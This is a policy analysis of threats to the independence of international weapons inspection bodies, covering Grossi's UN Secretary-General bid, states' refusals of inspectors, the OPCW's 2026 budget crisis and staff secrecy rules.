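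In *Revitalization of the work of the General Assembly* (2025), the UN General Assembly asked that candidates for Secretary-General with posts in the UN system "should consider suspending their work" during the campaign, to avoid conflicts of interest. Grossi replied that he had considered it and that the nature of his job required him to stay, according to PassBlue's *Grossi Holds On to His IAEA Job While Running for UN Boss* (2026). Rebeca Grynspan, the Costa Rican head of the UN's trade and development body, heeded the request, according to PassBlue's *Grynspan Aims for the High Road in Her UN Secretary-General Race* (2026).

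A former senior UN official described the danger to PassBlue. If something happened at Zaporizhzhia and Grossi wanted to take a hard line, Russia could tell him to back off, and he would know that Russia could veto his candidacy. The official did not claim that this had happened. An acting head who was not campaigning might find it easier to stand firm.

Others pointed to Iran. Jean Krasno, who chairs a campaign for a woman Secretary-General and so has a reason to oppose Grossi, said he had quietly helped the American and Israeli case by calling Iran non-compliant shortly before the attacks of June 2025. Iran accused him of giving Israel an excuse to attack, according to The National's *Rafael Grossi hits out at 'absent' UN in global wars* (2026). But the Board had asked in November 2024 for a full assessment of Iran by spring 2025, so the timing was not entirely his choice. Sam Daws, who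 worked in Kofi Annan's office at the UN, told PassBlue that Grossi had been "quite a neutral, steady, international civil servant".

Grossi's UN campaign and the agency's work became harder to separate. In November 2026 he nominated a Russian official as one of his deputies, and Ukraine's foreign minister linked the choice to his candidacy, according to La Nación's *Polémica en plena carrera por la ONU* (2026). Grossi said he had chosen a professional, not a country.

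If he was courting the permanent members, he had not won them over by early December. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reported that in the Security Council's tenth straw poll, on 30 November, seven members encouraged his candidacy and eight, including three of the five with a veto, discouraged it. Earlier that month he had received nine votes in favour and four against. Grynspan led with eleven to four, but two permanent members opposed her, and on 4 December the Council still had not agreed on anyone.

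These results do not show whether campaigning biased his work. An official may lose votes because he refused to please a government, or because he tried to please one and annoyed another, and nobody can observe the report he might have written without a campaign. If he loses, he will also have to go on inspecting for governments that know he wanted their votes and did not get them.

### One term, and no campaigning

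A single non-renewable term would remove the hope of reappointment. Ivonne Baki, another candidate for Secretary-General, has proposed a single five-year term for that post so that its holder can take tough decisions without worrying about re-election, according to Infokava's *UN Security Council fails for 10th time to pick Guterres successor*. Four years would probably be too short, because a new head of a verification body needs time to learn the work and win governments' trust. The International Criminal Court's prosecutor serves a single nine-year term, so there is precedent for a longer term.

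The members would lose a mild way to get rid of a poor head. They would also be stuck with a bad choice for longer, which might make them fight harder over the appointment or settle on someone who offends nobody.

A single term might also make dismissal more tempting, because a hostile government could not wait to block a renewal and would have removal as its only option. The United States was in this position with Bustani, who was already in his second and last term. A single term therefore needs a strong removal rule, with stated grounds, a hearing before people who are not the members' delegates, and a majority of all members, not only of those who vote. The motion against Bustani would have failed under such a rule.

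A ban on seeking other posts while in office would deal with Grossi's case more directly, and would also have covered Zerbo's 2019 run to lead the IAEA. In Verfassungsblog's *Campaigning From Within* (2026), Noam Morris and Ashley Stanley-Ryan think it is unrealistic even to expect heads to suspend their work while campaigning, because they depend on regular contact with governments and their absence may harm the organisation. They would instead ask candidates to keep their office and campaign apart, to take care with public statements and, if they lose, to discuss with the winner whether they can stay on.

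Those commitments would be hard to check, since the same meeting with a foreign minister can serve both purposes. The IAEA's experience also weakens the claim that its head cannot be spared, because inspections continued while Feruta ran the agency for more than four months after Amano's death. But he was a candidate for the permanent job, so a stand-in may have a conflict of interest too. A rule for acting heads would also have to bar them from seeking the permanent job.

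The simplest rule would let the head run for any other post, but only after resigning. This might put off some ambitious people, and it would not stop a head from quietly preparing a campaign while in office. One of Grossi's critics told PassBlue that he had probably begun planning his bid in early 2024, well before anyone nominated him. A waiting period of, say, two years before taking another international post would do more, because the head would have less to gain from pleasing governments in the final months in office. But it would work only if governments honoured it when choosing their candidates, and a state could still reward a helpful head with a post at home.

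## Hiring inspectors and the state's right to refuse them

Governments can also influence the choice of inspectors. Member states wrote the hiring rules and track how many posts go to their own nationals. A state that receives inspections can then refuse particular inspectors.

### Competence first, then geography

Article VII of the IAEA Statute makes "efficiency, technical competence, and integrity" the paramount consideration in hiring. Subject to that, the agency must take account of members' contributions and recruit as widely across the world as possible. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets the same priorities but leaves out contributions, and it reserves professional posts for citizens of its member states.

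The clause on contributions lets large contributors argue for more jobs, and the agency uses it to calculate which regions are underrepresented on its staff. According to the IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025), 1,136 professionals from 108 of the 180 member states held regular posts on 1 June 2025. The largest groups were 98 Americans, 69 French, 62 Austrians (Austria hosts the agency) and 61 Britons. Relative to their shares of the budget, North America had 31 too few staff and the Far East 52 too few. Japan, one of the largest contributors, had 21 staff.

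The five permanent members of the UN Security Council supplied 311 of the professionals, or 27 per cent, and four of the six deputy directors-general. The other two deputies came from Italy and Morocco. The figures count inspectors together with other professionals, so they do not show which countries the inspectors come from.

The agency received an average of 142 applications for each professional vacancy, so hiring widely need not lower standards, but some skills are very scarce. Few countries enrich uranium, so few people know how an operator could misuse a centrifuge plant. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises from helping others make a bomb, which limits who can judge a suspected weapon design. The best candidates for these jobs tend to come from the countries with the most at stake.

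### Seven years at the OPCW

The OPCW calls itself a non-career organisation, and its staff rules normally limit service to seven years. An inspector typically starts on a three-year contract and needs extensions to stay longer. The IAEA also rotates some of its staff, but many stay until they retire. It expected to lose 360 professionals over seven years, of whom 277 would reach retirement age and 83 were already on their final contracts.

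The OPCW's members wanted to avoid a permanent staff that was attached to its jobs, and turnover also frees posts for other nationalities. The seven-year limit may make inspectors braver in their final year, when they have no extension to lose. Before that, every extension gives managers some leverage over them.

The organisation also loses a lot of experience because of the limit. If everyone served exactly seven years and arrivals were evenly spaced, one inspector in seven would leave each year, and inspectors would have served only three and a half years on average. Like UNSCOM, the OPCW needs people who have handled nerve agents, and they are hard to replace. The Conference has acknowledged the problem and allowed extensions beyond seven years for staff who verified the destruction of declared stockpiles.

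Inspectors who leave often return to the armed forces or defence laboratories they came from. An inspector in the fifth or sixth year may be thinking about a job at their home defence ministry, which gives that government much the same influence over them as a secondment would. A single contract of ten or twelve years would keep more expertise and remove the pressure to seek extensions, but many inspectors would still need a job at home afterwards.

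### How a state accepts or refuses an inspector

Most states without nuclear weapons have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all their nuclear material. Under the IAEA's model text for these agreements, the agency must get the state's consent for each inspector. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), in slides on safeguards, summarises the rule as "inspectors are approved by the inspected". The Director-General sends the state the person's name, qualifications, nationality and grade, and the state has 30 days to answer. If it objects, then or later, the agency must propose someone else.

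The procedure is older than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *The Agency's Inspectors*, which went to the IAEA's General Conference in 1961, already provided for a written proposal and an answer within 30 days.

Many states have also accepted the Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in 1997 to give inspectors more information and wider access. The protocol changed the consent process so that an inspector approved by the Board is designated unless the state objects within three months of the Director-General's notice.

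| | Comprehensive safeguards agreement | Additional Protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who proposes | Director-General | Director-General, after Board approval | Secretariat, with one list for all members |
| Time to answer | 30 days | Three months | 30 days after acknowledging the list |
| If the state stays silent | No designation | Inspector designated | Inspector designated |
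| Later objection | At any time; the Director-General withdraws the designation immediately | Same | At any time, with effect after 30 days, but not against a team already announced |
| Repeated refusal | Director-General refers it to the Board | Same, under the main agreement | Director-General refers it to the Executive Council |

Whether a state's silence counts as acceptance matters because a state that dislikes an inspector may prefer not to say so. East Germany's agreement, printed in its official law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1972), let the Director-General designate only officials whom the government had accepted. A government with such an agreement could delay an appointment by not replying to the proposal. Under the Additional Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention, it must refuse in writing, and the Director-General can count the refusals and show them to other members.

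Visas can delay inspectors even after a state has accepted them. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to issue multiple-entry visas, valid for at least two years, within 30 days of acknowledging the list of inspectors. Members must also accept enough inspectors for the secretariat to rotate its teams.

None of the three texts requires a state to give a reason for refusing an inspector or limits how many it may refuse. The only recourse is the governing organ, where the other members have to decide how many refusals are too many. A state can therefore try to shape its inspection teams by nationality. Roger Richter, an American who resigned from the IAEA's inspectorate in 1981, told the US Senate that since 1976 only Soviet and Hungarian inspectors had gone to Iraq, which was then on good terms with Moscow.

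### Iraq's expulsion of the Americans

After the Gulf War Iraq lost the right to refuse inspectors, but in 1997 it tried to take it back. On 29 October it announced that UNSCOM could no longer use Americans on its inspection teams and gave those in the country a week to leave. It accused the Americans of dragging out the inspections so that sanctions would stay in place.

UNSCOM kept sending teams that included Americans, and when Iraqi officials stopped the Americans at the gate, the teams called off the inspections. On 12 November the Security Council unanimously condemned Iraq and restricted travel by officials who had obstructed the inspectors. Iraq expelled the Americans the next day. Butler, UNSCOM's head, then withdrew nearly everyone else, because he would not let Iraq decide which nationalities could inspect. Russia negotiated a settlement, and the inspectors, including the Americans,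 returned on 21 November.

Butler had protected the principle, but UNSCOM lost about three weeks of normal inspections in the standoff. During that time he told the Security Council that Iraq had moved some equipment out of view of UNSCOM's cameras. A state can therefore benefit from refusing inspectors even if it later backs down.

Iraq also had reason to object to the make-up of the teams. In January 1998 it stopped a team led by Scott Ritter, in which nine of the 16 members were American and five were British. Those two countries were the most in favour of military action against Iraq, and later reports about hidden listening equipment made Iraq's suspicion look more reasonable. The following month UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan agreed that senior diplomats would accompany inspectors to eight presidential sites. This reassured Iraq about who took part, but it added people without technical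 training to a technical inspection.

### Iran's removal of experienced inspectors

On 16 September 2023 Iran told the IAEA that it was withdrawing the designation of several inspectors. News outlets reported that there were eight and that they were French and German. Grossi said they had unique knowledge of enrichment technology and that Iran had now removed about a third of the core group of experienced inspectors assigned to it. If both figures are right, that group had about two dozen people.

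Iran had the legal right to do this under the *Agreement Between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, in force since 1974, and Grossi acknowledged it. He called the step disproportionate and unprecedented and said it seriously affected the agency's work. Iran's foreign ministry said it was responding to the United States, Britain, France and Germany, which had criticised Iran at a Board meeting that week. It accused them of misusing the Board for political ends.

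"Unprecedented" describes the expertise lost in 2023 better than the number of inspectors refused. In January 2007, a month after the Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran, Iran barred 38 inspectors, and the agency said it still had enough to do its job. In 2010 Iran barred two more, whom it accused of false reporting, and Amano, then the Director-General, defended their professionalism. The seriousness of a refusal depends on how much the refused inspectors know about the country's plants and how long the agency would need to train replacements. The number refused is a poor measure because it would make 2007 look far worse than 2023.

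The 2010 case is in some ways more worrying, because Iran said it objected to the inspectors because of their reporting. That gives inspectors who want to keep working on an important country a motive to write cautiously, and gives a Director-General a motive to propose people the state will tolerate. Outsiders would not see either effect.

The agency protested in 2023, and Grossi asked Iran to reconsider, but he could not send the inspectors back. In June 2024, almost nine months after the withdrawals, the Board passed a resolution calling on Iran to reverse them. In 1997 the Security Council had responded to Iraq in two weeks. In November 2024 Iran said it would consider accepting four more experienced inspectors, but a few months later the agency reported that Iran had not accepted them.

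Solving this problem would require new treaty language. A 30-day delay like the Chemical Weapons Convention's would have given the agency a month to use the inspectors' knowledge and brief their successors. A cap on the share of experienced inspectors that a state may refuse each year would go further. States might resist a cap, since the right of refusal also protects them against spies, but they could still reject a few people they really distrusted.

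### A Russian deputy at the IAEA

Ukraine could refuse Alexey Ferapontov as an inspector on its territory, but it has no right to refuse staff at the agency's headquarters. Ferapontov is deputy head of Rostekhnadzor, Russia's nuclear and industrial safety regulator. On 16 November 2026 Grossi sent the Board's 35 members a note proposing him as deputy director general for nuclear energy, AP reported. The note also proposed an American to run the Department of Management and a North Macedonian as a director in the Department of Safeguards. The Director-General appoints staff, so the Board did not have to approve any of them.

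Ukraine imposed sanctions on Ferapontov in February 2023 for helping to extend Russian regulatory control over the occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. Rostekhnadzor has issued Russian operating licences for three of the plant's six reactors, and Ferapontov made an official visit there in April 2024 (Digges 2026, *IAEA defends appointment of sanctioned Russian official despite Ukrainian and EU outcry*).

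Ukraine's ministries argued that the appointment breached the integrity standard in Article VII, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *MFA, Energy Ministry express outrage over appointment of Russian official*. They said they objected to Ferapontov's actions, not his citizenship, and asked other members to seek a review of the decision through the Statute's mechanisms.

Greenpeace wrote to Grossi and the Board's members to warn of "Russia's possible leverage" over a Director-General who needed Russian support to become UN Secretary-General, as quoted in Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine protests IAEA chief's plan to appoint sanctioned Russian official as deputy*. Greenpeace offered no evidence of a bargain, and La Nación reported that Russia had publicly criticised Grossi's record in Ukraine.

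Grossi maintained that he had chosen a person and not a country. In Kyiv Independent's *'Normal staffing issue'* he added that another Russian had held the post before "and there was no public outcry about that". That was wrong, because Greenpeace had publicly protested that the presence of that Russian, Mikhail Chudakov, undermined the agency's credibility. Chudakov had held the post since 2015 and came from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, whose staff work at the occupied plant. Grossi had answered such criticism himself, saying in Espreso's *IAEA Director General Grossi responds to accusations against his Russian deputy* that Chudakov worked for the agency and not for Russia. The agency suspended Chudakov in September 2026 over a book he had published under a pseudonym, which contained derogatory remarks about women and sexual minorities, and not over his Rosatom past.

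Grossi also weakened his defence a little by mentioning that the previous holder of the post was Russian too, which is odd if nationality does not matter. Russia's mission in Vienna pointed out more directly that Soviet or Russian officials have traditionally led the department, according to UNN's *The head of the IAEA appointed a Russian as his deputy* (2026). That makes the post look like something Russia expects to keep.

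The protests did not change the outcome. On 21 November a Russian diplomat in Vienna confirmed that Grossi had approved the appointment. The European Union said it regretted the decision, and Ukraine demanded on 24 November that Grossi reverse it. On 3 December Grossi was still defending it. Ferapontov was due to start in early 2027. He will not run safeguards inspections, and another department handles the agency's safety work at Zaporizhzhia. The direct risk to inspection findings is therefore small, but Ukraine now has a reason to distrust the agency's senior management about Zaporizhzhia, the nuclear site where it most needs an independent observer.

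### Does a mix of nationalities protect judgment?

Hiring inspectors from many countries gives some protection against bias and accusations of bias. If an Indian, a Swede and a Brazilian sign the same inspection report, a government will find it harder to dismiss the report as an enemy's work. Inspectors may also notice and object to a slanted interpretation by a colleague from another country. UNSCOM relied heavily on Americans and Britons, and its example shows how easily a team drawn from too few countries can lose credibility.

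But governments also want posts because they expect to benefit from them. *Who Runs the International System?* (Novosad and Werker, 2019) examines the nationalities of the UN secretariat's most senior officials over 60 years. Small, rich democracies such as the Nordic countries were the most over-represented. States with more economic and military power, or more investment in diplomacy, also held more of these posts, even after the study allowed for the UN's duty to hire for competence and integrity.

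An official's nationality can also affect decisions. The EU's agriculture commissioners promise to act independently of their governments, but *Towards the Greater Good?* (Gehring and Schneider, 2018) found that a country's share of the whole EU budget rose by about one percentage point, or €850 million a year, when one of its nationals held the job. An inspector probably has less room for favouritism, because colleagues can check a measurement. However, a manager who decides which lead to follow or which site to visit first has about as much discretion as a commissioner, and colleagues can't check that decision against a measurement.

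Hiring from many countries spreads these biases out in the hope that they cancel, but does not remove them. This may work for an annual report that many people edit, but it works less well for a single inspection, where one person may control the key decision.

Inspection treaties can deal with conflicts of interest more directly. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of cheating can ask for a challenge inspection, and no national of either state may join the team. A similar rule could cover past employers, since someone who has worked for a government on a disputed site has a stronger conflict of interest than someone who only holds its passport. At the IAEA, such a rule would keep Ferapontov out of any decision about Zaporizhzhia without stopping the agency from hiring Russians.

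## Who pays, and what happens when a large payer stops

Governments can also put pressure on a secretariat by withholding money, because member states pay for nearly all of its inspectors' salaries, flights and laboratory work.

### How a budget comes together

The Director-General drafts a programme of work and a budget for one or two years. The council or board reviews the draft, and the conference adopts it. Each member is then legally bound to pay a share of the budget, called its assessed contribution.

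The OPCW bases these shares on the United Nations scale, which starts from each country's share of world income, gives discounts to poor and heavily indebted countries, and caps the largest payer at 22 per cent. The smallest members pay 0.001 per cent, or about €800 a year at the OPCW. The United States owed about €17 million for 2026. The IAEA adapts the same scale and charges poorer members less for safeguards.

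| | Regular budget | Spending on verification | Largest payers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IAEA | More than €400 million a year | A little under 40 per cent, for safeguards | United States about a quarter, then China, Japan and Germany |
| OPCW | €82.9 million for 2026 | €33.2 million | United States about 21 per cent, China close behind |
| Test-ban organisation | About $130 million a year | Most of it, for the monitoring network and data analysis | United States a little over a fifth, then China |

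The OPCW's Conference can adopt a budget by a two-thirds majority. In 2021 it approved its first two-year budget by 102 votes to 12, with 18 abstentions, according to The Trench's *26th Session of the Conference of the States Parties (CSP-26)*. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a regional body of 57 states, needs all its members to agree on a budget. According to Vindobona's *Agreement Reached Just Before the Summit* (2026), the OSCE went five years after 2021 without a regular budget and ran on monthly allowances frozen at the 2021 level, and when its members agreed on a 2026 budget, they cut it by about ten per cent and eliminated more than 100 posts. They adopted the 2027 budget on 27 November 2026 (OSCE, 2026).

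Majority voting prevents that kind of deadlock at the OPCW. But a large payer that loses the vote can still refuse to pay its share, and the result may be much the same.

### The reserve and the penalty for not paying

A secretariat pays salaries every month, but its members' dues arrive irregularly. The OPCW covers the difference from its Working Capital Fund, a cash reserve that its members want to keep at €8–9 million, or five to six weeks of spending. The OPCW was already short of cash in September 2019, when late dues forced it to take €2.5 million from the reserve.

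Dues that arrive after the year ends create another problem, because the secretariat can no longer spend them on that year's inspections. OPCW (2025), the Conference's budget decision for 2026 and 2027, explains that late dues have historically made up most of what the rules call a "cash surplus". An organisation that had to cancel missions for lack of cash can therefore report a surplus later. The surplus for 2023 was €3.4 million, and the Conference moved about half of it into a fund for cybersecurity and building security, which had become more urgent after demonstrators forced their way into the headquarters in 2021.

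Members disagree about how to use surpluses. The Conference cut the number of industry inspections to 210 for 2026 but approved 241 for 2027. India (2025) pointed out that the secretariat had carried out 241 a year until a few years earlier, and suggested using the 2024 surplus to protect the higher number if money ran short. Under the budget decision, that surplus was expected to keep members' dues from rising in 2027.

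Under both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the IAEA Statute, a member loses its vote if its arrears equal or exceed its dues for the preceding two full years. Either organisation's conference can let the member vote anyway if it accepts that the member failed to pay for reasons beyond its control. In the test-ban organisation, a signatory can lose its vote after one year.

The two-year rule lets a large payer withhold a lot of money without losing its vote. If the United States still owed the OPCW €13.6 million for 2026 and had no older debts, it could pay nothing in 2027 and finish the year owing about €31 million, below the two-year threshold of about €34 million. It would keep its vote until 2028. A member near the limit can also pay just enough to stay under it, as the United States did at the UN in 1999.

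Even when a state in arrears loses its vote, the penalty brings in no money. In the Conference the United States would lose one vote out of 193. Losing its vote on the Executive Council would matter more, because a minority can block decisions there. Still, a rich state has other ways to influence an organisation, while a poor state in arrears may have only its vote. In November 2025 the Conference called on 32 members, about one in six, to pay their arrears or propose a payment plan.

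### The OPCW runs out of money

In October 2026 *The Washington Post* reported that the United States had paid about 20 per cent of its dues for the year to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, according to ПРАЙМ's *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026). Gregory Koblentz, an American chemical and biological weapons expert, later gave Reuters the same figure. Both reports may come from the same source.

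On Friday 20 November, Director-General Sabrina Dallafior told her staff by email that the organisation's largest payer had still not paid in full. The following Monday she told the Conference that members still owed about €20 million in 2026 dues. The Times of Israel reported in *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) that the €8 million reserve was already gone.

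| | € million |
| --- | --- |
| Budget for 2026 | 82.9 |
| Unpaid dues, all members | about 20 |
| US dues for 2026 | 17 |
| US payments by October (20 per cent) | 3.4 |
| US arrears | 13.6 |
| Arrears of all other members | about 6.4 |

On these figures, the United States accounted for 68 per cent of the gap. The share would be smaller if the United States paid anything between October and late November. El Balad (2026) puts the American debt at about $17 million, which would make the share larger, but that figure appears to confuse the debt with the full bill of €17 million.

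If the United States had paid on time, the OPCW's reserve could have covered every other member's late payments, with more than €1 million left over. Without the US payment, the reserve covered less than half of the shortfall. The remaining €12 million or so equals more than seven weeks of spending.

Dallafior asked every division of the secretariat to pause operations from 1 December while it reviewed its plans for 2027. Коммерсантъ's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026) reports that she also warned that the organisation might have to stop operations from 1 January to avoid taking on commitments it could not pay for. The pause can save only part of the missing money, because much of the organisation's monthly cost of about €7 million goes on salaries, which the OPCW must pay whether or not inspectors travel.

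Since the fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, inspectors and the new Syrian authorities have found large quantities of chemical weapons that his government never declared. They were preparing to destroy these weapons when the money ran out. El Balad reports that the shortfall also threatens investigations in Ukraine and the ability to respond to a new emergency, for instance in Sudan.

In its response on 24 November, the US State Department declined to discuss specific payments but said it cared about both the OPCW's mission and efficient use of the budget, according to Head Topics' *OPCW事務局長が財政危機を表明 米国拠出金未納が主因* (2026).

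Meanwhile, members had to settle the budget for 2027. The rules let them revise a two-year budget halfway through, following the same steps as for the original (OPCW, 2024). In 2025 the Conference had approved a provisional €82.0 million for 2027, and TASS (2026) reported that changes to it were on the agenda for the afternoon of 23 November. A revision could reduce the work planned for 2027 or change what members owed, but it could not make anyone pay, and the missing €20 million was already due under a budget the Conference had adopted.

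### Money with a purpose attached

Germany gave the OPCW €1.4 million and Spain gave €350,000 in November, El Balad reports. Together that is less than a tenth of the gap. These were earmarked contributions, meaning voluntary payments tied to a stated purpose. They went into trust funds for work such as the Syria missions and training, so the OPCW could not use them to pay its general bills.

Voluntary contributions did not fully protect the purposes they were meant for either. Dallafior wrote in the email that the December pause would cover activities partly funded by voluntary contributions, including deployments to Syria. The work in Syria also needs permanent staff, security and equipment, and the regular budget pays for much of this.

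In their 2025 budget decision, the OPCW's members had chosen voluntary contributions as the Syria mission's main source of money, "insofar as sustainable". They also set up a special fund for Syria, which appeared in the budget for the first time, as the Republic of Korea's *Biennial Program and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025) noted with approval. But they put only €438,498 of old late payments into it and declared that it set no precedent. The same decision encouraged the secretariat and members to move all core activities gradually into the regular budget.

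The United States also supported the OPCW beyond its dues. In *Chemical Security Is National Security*, Koblentz (2026) warns that the US government has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

The IAEA relies on voluntary support for safeguards even in normal years. Donors give its safeguards department roughly €20–30 million a year on top of the regular budget. More than 20 governments also run support programmes, which develop equipment, train inspectors and pay for the cost-free experts described earlier. The agency lists what it needs, and each government decides which items to support.

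In 2015 Amano estimated that monitoring the nuclear deal with Iran would cost the IAEA €9.2 million a year, and he asked members for voluntary contributions to cover it. The agency later moved much of the cost into its regular budget. Until then, one of the world's most contested inspection jobs depended on voluntary funding from governments, many of which had a strong interest in the result.

Research on earmarking mostly concerns aid and development bodies. The political scientist Erin Graham argues that earmarked money gives each donor something like a private contract with the organisation, so the members as a group lose control over what it does. Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg found in 2023, after studying more than 7,500 projects at development banks and similar bodies, that earmarked money made projects perform worse and cost more to supervise. They attribute this mainly to the extra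 reporting donors demand.

Neither result proves that earmarking changes what inspectors conclude, and it is more likely to change what they look at. A donor that pays for extra inspections in one country makes the secretariat more likely to find something there, without needing to influence the report. Inspections of countries that no donor cares about have to compete for money from the regular budget.

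The secretariat can reduce this problem by accepting money for broad purposes, such as equipment for all inspectors, and refusing gifts for work on a named country. But a strict rule against such gifts would have cost the OPCW much of its money for Syria, where the extra work uncovered weapons the country had hidden for years.

### Ways to protect the budget

The simplest remedy is a larger reserve. The OPCW would need about €17 million to cover a full year without American dues, roughly twice its current target. But the money would have to come from the same members, and a large reserve might make them less worried about paying late. The reserve would also run out if a dispute lasted into a second year.

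Members could pay each year's dues during the year before, so that the secretariat would know by January how much it could spend. The OPCW already asks for payment within 30 days of its request, but many governments ignore the deadline. For decades, the United States has paid many international organisations late in the calendar year, from the budget for the fiscal year that starts that October. To switch to advance payment, it would have to pay two years' dues, about €34 million, in one year. Congress would have to agree to that, and a treaty can't easily force it to.

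Budgets that cover more years give governments fewer occasions to bargain over money. The OPCW's two-year budgets let it plan further ahead, but they did not prevent the 2026 crisis, since dues still arrive year by year. A long budget can also lock in a low figure. When the OPCW adopted its first two-year budget, Fernando Arias, then the Director-General, complained of "a decade of unmitigated loss of purchasing power" under frozen budgets. Members can cut a budget's real value by about 18 per cent without breaking any rule if they freeze it for ten years at 2 per cent inflation.

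A lower cap on each member's share would do more. If nobody paid more than 10 per cent, the loss of one large payer would cost the OPCW about €8 million, which its existing reserve could just cover. But the United States and China each pay about a fifth now, so everyone else's dues would have to rise by about 36 per cent. Many of those members are poor, and some of the richer ones already complain about the cost. The cap would also roughly halve the dues of the two largest economies, whose governments might still expect the same influence.

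An endowment would free the secretariat from annual dues. At a payout of 4 per cent, the OPCW would need about €2.1 billion to produce €83 million a year. A fund of about €830 million could pay for verification alone. A government that will not pay €17 million is unlikely to give hundreds of millions, and private donors would bring their own interests. If someone did provide the money, members would lose their most effective way to discipline a badly run secretariat. Whoever managed the investments would also become a target for pressure.

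UNMOVIC came closest to having its own income, since no government had to vote money for it each year. When the Security Council allowed Iraq to sell oil under UN supervision in the 1990s, it set aside 0.8 per cent of the revenue for weapons inspections. Iraq sold about $64 billion of oil under the programme, so this share came to roughly $500 million for UNSCOM and UNMOVIC together.

The arrangement depended on conditions that few bodies will have. Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions, and the UN controlled the account that received Iraq's oil money. Most states would not agree to pay for their own inspection on such terms. The money also did not protect UNMOVIC from the decision to invade Iraq. It continued to pay for UNMOVIC's staff for four years after the inspectors left the country.

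The Chemical Weapons Convention applies a milder version of the same idea by making members pay for verifying the destruction of their own weapons. This income fell as the declared stockpiles were destroyed, and the OPCW expected only about €248,000 from it in 2026. An AI body could charge the inspected party through a levy on computing, and the income from it would not fall as inspections succeeded.

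Of these options, a lower cap with a somewhat larger reserve looks the most practical for a new organisation, because its members could agree on both before any of them got used to a particular share. For an existing body, doubling the reserve would be easier, since it would not shift costs from the largest economies to everyone else.

### Pressure or neglect?

The United States has sometimes withheld money to put pressure on international organizations. In September 1982 the IAEA's General Conference rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation. The American delegation walked out, and the United States suspended its participation and its payments. Congress made further payments depend on confirmation that Israel could take part fully. The agency gave that confirmation early in 1983, and the United States returned and resumed paying. Its demand was public and concerned membership, not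 an inspection finding. The alleged American threat to withhold dues over José Bustani would also have tied payment to a demand.

The 2026 arrears don't fit that pattern well. Since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, his government has cut funding for some UN bodies and left many dues unpaid, Head Topics reports, and he has called the UN wasteful. In August 2025 the White House moved to cancel about $520 million that Congress had approved for international organisations. A government cutting so widely could easily leave the OPCW short without objecting to any of its findings.

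The withholding also hurts American interests. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, notes that the State Department had identified the two agencies facing shortages as directly advancing US national security. Her employer, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, usually favours a hard line on weapons proliferation and is not a habitual critic of American power. It is hard to see what Washington would gain from delaying the destruction of Assad's weapons.

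Even so, the State Department's reference to efficiency could mean that it wants something from the OPCW, such as a smaller budget. That would put pressure on management and could affect the findings only indirectly.

Comparing payments would give better evidence. If the United States paid other organisations on time and only the OPCW late, neglect would be a weaker explanation, especially if the delay began soon after an unwelcome report. Letters or minutes linking payment to a named investigation would be stronger evidence still, as would a payment that arrived soon after the secretariat dropped a line of inquiry. Outsiders would find it hard to learn of a dropped inquiry, because published reports rarely mention decisions not to pursue something.

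A government's reason for stopping payment matters less to the secretariat than to outsiders. A Director-General whose secretariat has just run out of money knows which government can end the crisis, and she may hesitate over the next finding likely to upset Washington, even if nobody has asked her to.

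## Secrecy duties of staff and information supplied by states

Inspectors learn more than whether a state complies with its treaty. At a chemical plant they may see the production process and the list of customers. At a nuclear site they learn where the machines are and how deep underground, which would help anyone planning to bomb the site. Clothing and dust can also carry information, and the confidentiality policy in OPCW (2018) covers both.

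States therefore make secrecy a condition of access. They disclose enough to show that they comply, and the organisation promises to learn no more than it needs and to protect what it learns.

Secrecy also helps to keep the secretariat independent. A government that could read the inspectors' files would have a reason to steer inspections towards sites it was curious about, and other members would start to treat the inspectors as its spies. UNSCOM's standing collapsed after reports that American intelligence had used it for spying.

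### The OPCW's rules

The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* is part of the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it binds every member. Information is confidential if the state that supplied it marks it as confidential, or if the Director-General thinks its release could damage that state or the operation of the treaty. The organization's confidentiality policy sorts this information into three levels.

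| Level | What a leak could do | Typical contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted | Harm the treaty's credibility or someone's interests | General reports on verification, routine letters |
| Protected | Cause substantial damage | Inspection reports and plans, unpublished production methods |
| Highly protected | Cause serious damage | Samples and their results, site plans, customer lists |

A state chooses the confidentiality level for the information it supplies, and its declarations can fall into any of the three levels. When the secretariat writes a document, the author proposes a level and the Director-General decides. The policy forbids states from using secrecy to hide a violation.

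The most useful rules limit how much information the secretariat holds. Inspectors may ask only for what their task requires and may not record unrelated things they see. Plans and photographs that matter for only one plant can stay locked up there. Headquarters staff should, as far as possible, store information in a form that does not identify the plant. Each job description states which secrets the employee needs to see, and a state gets at least 30 days' notice before anyone new gains access to files about it.

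Staff may not disclose confidential information, even after they leave. They also sign individual secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. Once an agreement expires, the general ban still applies, but the organisation can no longer rely on a signed contract in court.

The OPCW's Director-General must investigate if there is enough indication of a breach, or if any member state alleges one. During the investigation, the Director-General can suspend the suspect or stop their pay. Former staff can lose their retirement savings and any chance of working for the OPCW again, and the Director-General can impose these penalties without asking the disciplinary committee. If a serious breach has caused damage, the Director-General can waive the person's immunity so that a national court can hear the case. The Convention exempts the OPCW from liability for leaks by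 its staff.

These powers could be misused. A state that dislikes an inspector can force an inquiry by making an allegation. The Director-General can drop the inquiry for lack of evidence, but the inspector may still become more cautious. The Director-General also runs every investigation personally, which creates a conflict of interest if the leak came from the Director-General's own office.

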